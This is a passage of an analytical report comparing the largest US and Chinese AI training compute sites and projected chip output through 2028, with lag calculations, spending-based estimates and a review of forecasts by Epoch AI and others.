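The ratio between two sites equals the ratio between two training runs only if both developers use the same share of their site, for the same time, at the same utilisation. American laboratories currently have more reason to hold chips back from a final run, because they have more paying customers and run more experiments. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI could commit about 350,000 H100e to a final run if it divided its compute as it did in 2025. A Chinese laboratory that used all of Ulanqab would trail that run by only 2.8 to 1 in hardware, or 5.7 to 1 if its Ascends ran at half of Nvidia's utilisation.

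A Chinese laboratory could close part of the gap this way, but it would have fewer chips for its other work. American developers can respond by concentrating their own chips. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for 90 days, its run would be 18 to 36 times as large as a run of the same length at Ulanqab, based on Cunningham's range for Ascend utilisation. American developers could also link sites. The run of 2.5 million H100e that Epoch AI projected for late 2027 would need more chips than any single site is likely to have by then. It would use 10 times as much hardware as a Chinese site of 250,000 H100e.

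### The gap measured in time

The largest US site passed 100,000 H100e in September 2024, so Ulanqab, with 123,000, is about two years behind. The next table gives a more precise comparison, using Epoch AI's trend line, in which the largest US site grows 3.3-fold a year.

| Date | Largest Chinese site (H100e) | When the US trend reached that size | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | 123,000 | Nov 2024 | 13 months |
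| Nov 2026 | 123,000 | Nov 2024 | 25 months |
| Sept 2027, Epoch AI's projection | 388,000 | Oct 2025 | 23 months |
| Dec 2027, central estimate | 250,000 | June 2025 | 31 months |
| Dec 2028, central estimate | 450,000 | Dec 2025 | 37 months |

Ulanqab's lag increased by a year during 2026 because the site stopped growing. If the tenant fills all nine buildings with 910Cs on time, the lag will stay at about two years in September 2027. With fewer or weaker chips, the lag will be about two and a half years at the end of 2027 and three years at the end of 2028.

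While the US record follows its trend, the lag can be calculated directly from the ratio:

lag in years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(3.3)

A ratio of 12 gives a lag of 2.1 years, which matches the table for November 2026. The formula stops working in 2027, when the American record is likely to fall below its trend. The ratio would then drop to 8, for which the formula gives a lag of 21 months, but the US would have reached the Chinese site's size 31 months earlier. The ratio would improve for China mainly because American construction had slowed.

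A laboratory with all of Nusajaya would lag by about nine months, since the US trend passed 584,000 H100e in February 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's best chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. Huawei's sites are less far behind than its chips because site owners can use more chips and electricity.

### How published projections compare

Epoch AI's forecast and McGuire's aggressive case both have Huawei producing about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. McGuire's case has both companies making more chips than Epoch AI expects, with 2 million from Huawei and 6.75 million from Nvidia. For 2027, his aggressive case gives 2%, or 50 to 1, which is in the middle of the range calculated here, and his median case gives 1%.

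McGuire and Epoch AI differ over what limits Huawei because only Epoch AI models its memory supply. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's most optimistic calculation for China assumes that memory makers start 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, about a seventh of what Nvidia should produce in 2028.

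Projections based on spending give a smaller gap. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invested about seven times as much as their Chinese competitors in AI data centers, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. Chinese companies also get less compute for their money. Epoch AI estimates that Ulanqab cost about $68,000 per H100e, compared with $31,000 at Abilene and $15,000 at Hyperion. Multiplying the sevenfold spending ratio by the cost ratio between Ulanqab and Abilene gives a compute ratio of about 15 to 1. Using the ninefold spending ratio and Hyperion's cost gives about 40 to 1, which is close to the ratio of annual chip output for 2027.

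A comment under the forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* uses the same method with lower figures. The commenter, who appears to have worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, estimates that American investment is four to five times Chinese investment and that Huawei's CloudMatrix is about half as cost-efficient as American hardware. These figures imply a ratio of 8:1 to 10:1, close to the central estimates for sites. The research institute RAND similarly put the US lead in high-performance GPU clusters at up to tenfold, according to Sinolytics.

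Spending also suggests that the high estimates for China in 2028 would be hard to reach. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects. Epoch AI puts the cost of Ulanqab's nine buildings at $26.5 billion, so the region's signed projects would pay for roughly one such campus. However, the $27 billion may exclude the chips, as the budgets of some Chinese projects seem to.

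Arguments for a narrower gap usually rest on the quality of Chinese systems rather than the number China can build. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", but Blablová and Rahman replied that Chinese developers still depended on Nvidia chips and couldn't get enough domestic ones. They did see the gap closing in memory bandwidth, where Chinese chips had improved by about 24% a year and others by 13%, and thought the next generation might reach parity. That generation fell well short, with 4 TB/s for the Ascend 950DT and 22 TB/s for Nvidia's Rubin.

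Huawei also used size to compare its planned SuperCluster with xAI's older Colossus. In the keynote that Convequity reprints, the company called the SuperCluster 2.5 times as large, which is roughly the ratio of chip counts, but claimed only 1.3 times the peak speed.

Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, argues more carefully that larger systems and better software can make up for weak processors. This is a good reason to doubt the assumption that Ascends reach only half of Nvidia's utilisation. If Huawei's systems matched Nvidia's, the 2026 ratio would be 12 instead of 24. Better utilisation alone could hardly lower it much further, though. To cut the ratio from 12 to 5, Ulanqab's chips would have to run at 84% of their peak speed while Nvidia's ran at 35%, but even simple matrix multiplication reaches only 70% to 75% on an H100.

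Forecasts of China overtaking the United States mostly concern the 2030s. The CloudMatrix comment gives China a serious chance of doing so after 2030 if it learns to make the most advanced lithography machines and American companies run short of power. Ulanqab's IT power could already be within a factor of 2.3 of the largest US site's in early 2028. If China later had chips as efficient as Nvidia's, the ratio in computing power would be roughly the same.
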